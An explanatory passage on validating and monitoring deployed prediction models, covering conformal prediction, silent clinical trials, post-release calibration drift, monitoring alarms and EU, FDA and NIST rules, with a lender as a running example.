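A model with a lower ROC AUC can be better at identifying cases that are safe to decide without human review. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) compared two breast-cancer screening programs that US regulators had cleared. The researchers divided each program's scores into a low range for ruling out cancer, a high range for ruling it in, and a middle range for human review. The first program had the higher AUC, 0.928 to 0.882. But when the researchers allowed no missed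 cancers in the low range, the first program ruled out 16.7% of cases and the second 29.0%. At reliability targets below 95%, however, the first program left fewer cases for human review.

The comparison at zero missed cancers is fragile because each program's cutoff depends on a single low-scoring cancer. The cutoffs were also chosen using the same cases they were tested on, which guaranteed that the second program's 290 ruled-out cases would include no cancers. Even if the program had ruled out 290 new cases and none had cancer, the 95% upper bound on the cancer rate among ruled-out cases would be about 1%, which is high for screening, where most women don't have cancer. A hospital would have to set the cutoff on one group of patients and test it on another.

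### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction lets a model give a set of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. It works with any model and needs labelled calibration cases that the model didn't train on.

Suppose the lender has 99 calibration cases and wants sets that contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. For each case it calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true outcome, so a high score means a bad prediction. It sorts the scores and takes the one in position

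(n + 1) × 90% = 100 × 0.9 = 90

rounding up if necessary. Say the 90th smallest score is 0.70. For each new applicant, the set then includes every outcome with a probability of at least 0.30. An applicant with an 85% chance of repaying gets the set {repay}. One with a 60% chance gets {repay, default}, and the lender sends that case to a person.

The guarantee assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the 99 calibration cases. Its score is then equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions when all the scores are sorted together, so the chance that it is among the lowest 90 is at least 90%. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or its probabilities are uncalibrated, but a poor model produces more sets with both outcomes.

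The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it is an average over all cases. Suppose 400 of 1,000 applicants get both outcomes, which can't be wrong. The sets would still meet the 90% target if 100 of the other 600 were wrong, so the single answers would be right only 83% of the time. The average can also hide a weak slice. If the sets contain the right answer for 94% of most applicants but only 54% of a slice that makes up a tenth of them, overall coverage is

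0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54% = 90%

Calibrating separately on each slice fixes this if the lender can identify the slice in advance and has enough labelled cases from it.

A distribution shift breaks the guarantee because new cases are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. If that slice grows to 40% of applicants, coverage falls to

0.6 × 94% + 0.4 × 54% = 78%

The lender can correct for this by giving each calibration case from the slice a weight of 40/10, or 4, and every other case a weight of 60/90, or about 0.67. This works for covariate shift if the lender knows how the mix has changed and has calibration cases of every kind. It doesn't work for concept shift. In the mortgage example, the set {repay} would be right 10 percentage points less often in the new region, and the lender could learn this only from new outcomes.

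### Silent trials

A silent trial, like the one at Mass General Brigham, runs the model on live inputs without showing its predictions to the people making decisions. It can expose faults that don't show up in a stored dataset, such as a field that staff usually fill in after the model has to run. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* leaves it to the clinical team to decide when the model has passed, and says the length of the trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts.

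The lender's trial would be slow. If the lender makes 2,000 loans a month and 5% of borrowers default within a year, it needs two months of loans to expect 200 defaults, then another twelve months to observe them. It also never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. But it can check within weeks whether the model reads payslips correctly, and it can watch for early missed payments.

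Hospitals have published several silent trials. *From prediction to practice* describes a 13-month trial, on 5,882 appointments, of a model that predicts missed MRI appointments. The model's ROC AUC was 0.61, down from 0.65 in validation. The mix of appointments had changed, with prostate scans rising from 2–3% in the training period to 5% during the trial. The model's most useful feature was the reason for the appointment, and the share of reasons recorded as "None Given" later fell from 13–15% to 5–6%. The researchers think these changes explain part of the drop in performance. Even the validation score was modest, so the hospital already had reason to question whether the model was worth using before any drift occurred.

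*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a three-month trial in 2025 in which an AI system checked 884 clinical notes for side effects of cancer treatment. The system performed worse than it had in earlier tests on stored records. It agreed with human reviewers on the severity grade in 62% of notes, and on whether the treatment was the cause in 87%. The trial produced 31,824 judgments, but the 36 from each note are far from independent, so the number of notes is a better measure of the sample size.

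Performance doesn't always fall. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a model that predicts whether a child's hospital stay will be short or long was right 77.6% of the time over six months, consistent with its test results. With 1,052 cases, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the trial rules out a large drop but not a small one.

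Such trials are still uncommon in some fields. *Non-Invasive Blood Glucose Monitoring Using Machine Learning and Optical Approaches* found that only 2 of 37 studies reported testing on live or newly collected data, and neither reported it fully. The methods used in silent trials also vary widely. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes an international review that found no clear guidelines for running them.

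A silent trial can't show how people will react to the predictions. Loan officers might follow the model when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right. The lender can test this by first giving the predictions to a few officers and comparing their decisions with those of colleagues who handle similar applications without seeing the predictions.

### Monitoring after release

Passing every check doesn't guarantee that a model will keep working. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical systems at one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months after release. All four had met acceptance criteria set in advance, and nobody changed the models or their thresholds during the study. Each table cell gives the values from validation, the first six months of use and the period after that.

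| System | ROC AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| A. Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82 / 0.81 / 0.78 | 1.01 / 0.88 / 0.71 |
| B. Sepsis | 0.80 / 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.86 / 0.69 |
| C. Diagnosis from laboratory results and records | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 1.02 / 0.93 / 0.85 |
| D. Bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86 / 0.83 / 0.79 | 1.03 / 0.95 / 0.89 |

In systems A and B, calibration clearly worsened within six months while the AUC hardly moved, so a hospital that watched only the AUC would have noticed the problem late. System D fits this pattern less well, because its AUC fell by 3 points in the first six months and its calibration slope stayed fairly close to 1. Both measures are therefore worth tracking.

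Kopanitsa also looked for warning signs that can be detected before outcomes are known. Calibration tended to be worse when more inputs, such as recent vital signs or pending laboratory results, were missing at prediction time. The standardized coefficients for missing inputs ranged from −0.21 to −0.42 across the four systems, compared with −0.03 to −0.06 for changes in patient demographics. Late data was also a warning sign in three of the systems. A hospital can count missing fields every day, whereas confirmed diagnoses for system C took two to eight weeks.

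These are associations, so missing data and miscalibration could both have grown over time for some other reason, and a system followed for two years provides only 24 monthly values. The study also left out systems that their operators retrained or adjusted often, so it isn't evidence about models that receive regular maintenance. But counting missing fields takes little work, so the lender should do it anyway.

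The lender's monitoring plan should attach an action to each measurement. For example:

- If more than 5% of applications in a day lack an income figure, staff review those applications until someone finds the cause.
- If accuracy on 200 randomly chosen payslips falls below 80% in any month, the lender stops using the model on photographs.
- If the calibration slope for early missed payments falls below 0.8, the credit-risk manager stops using the predictions to set interest rates.
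- If two of these alarms occur in the same month, the executive named in the last check withdraws the model and the lender returns to its old scorecard.

The lender can fall back on the old scorecard only if it is kept in working order. If the fallback is manual review, the lender must know how many applications staff can handle in a day and which ones can wait.

### What official rules ask

The EU's AI Act classes assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that the Act doesn't define consistent performance or explain how to measure it. The Act sets no minimum accuracy and lets the provider choose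 the metric, so a provider could pick one that makes its model look robust.

Nolte and colleagues read the Act's documentation rules as requiring providers to report accuracy both overall and for the specific groups on whom they intend the system to be used. Article 15's robustness rules require systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and mention back-up plans as one way to achieve this. Systems that keep learning while in use must also be designed to handle feedback loops, in which a model's outputs affect its later training data.

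These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. For these products, the European Commission may limit some duties where product law already gives equal protection. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

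A system on the market before the relevant date can stay there without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. This gives a provider a reason to leave an old model unchanged even when monitoring suggests it needs updating. The lender should get legal advice on whether retraining would count as a significant change.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices that use AI. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what manufacturers should submit and how they should manage risk throughout a device's life. It is non-binding and was still a draft in July 2026. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a manufacturer can describe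 future changes in such a plan and then make them without a new submission for each one. This makes it easier to retrain a model that has drifted, but changes outside the plan can still require a new submission.

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and applies to any industry. It has four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (describe the use and its risks), measure (test) and manage (act on the results). Organizations that follow it are expected to show that a system is valid and reliable, document how far the results generalize, and have a way to switch the system off. It doesn't set a passing score either, so under all these rules the lender would have to choose and justify its own thresholds.

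### Whether fixed thresholds create false assurance

Critics object that a passing score can make a model seem safer than it is. The four systems that Kopanitsa followed, for example, all passed and then got worse.

A threshold may also tempt teams to keep testing new versions until one passes. Suppose a model's true accuracy on a slice is 78% and the threshold is 80%. On a sample of 200 cases, the model has about a 28% chance of scoring at least 80% by luck. If the team tries five equally good versions, each on a new sample, the chance that at least one passes is about 80%.

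The threshold may also measure the wrong thing. *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices* (Borfitz, 2026) reports an analysis that found only 3 of 1,357 FDA-authorized AI devices had been tested on whether they improved patients' health. Most reached the market because they were similar enough to an existing device. The other devices may still work, but a doctor could easily take authorization as proof of a benefit that nobody had measured. Leo Anthony Celi, one of the researchers, also doubts that checklists are enough, because people learn to game them.

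Celi's team proposes collecting evidence in stages: tests on varied stored data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and trials at several centres with at least 2,000 patients afterwards. The patient minimums are fixed thresholds too, although Celi says they are meant to provoke ideas rather than prescribe rules.

Having no threshold would still be worse, because the team could then accept whatever score its model achieved. The lender can also require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above the threshold, which makes passing by luck much harder. For a slice of 200 cases, the model would then need to score about 86%.

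Drift is a reason to keep applying thresholds after release. A monthly alarm for calibration slopes below 0.8 would have caught systems A and B in Kopanitsa's study but missed system D, whose AUC fell by 7 points, so the hospital would also have needed an alarm for drops in AUC. Such alarms are often missing. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, found that monitoring is widely recommended but that standards for when to act and who is responsible are incomplete. It cites a survey of implementation frameworks in which 84% covered planning and only 24% covered improvement after deployment.

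The objection is therefore a good argument against treating a pass as permanent, but not against setting thresholds. The lender can set its approval to expire after a fixed period, such as twelve months, and require a new decision sooner if it retrains the model, enters a new region or changes its application form.
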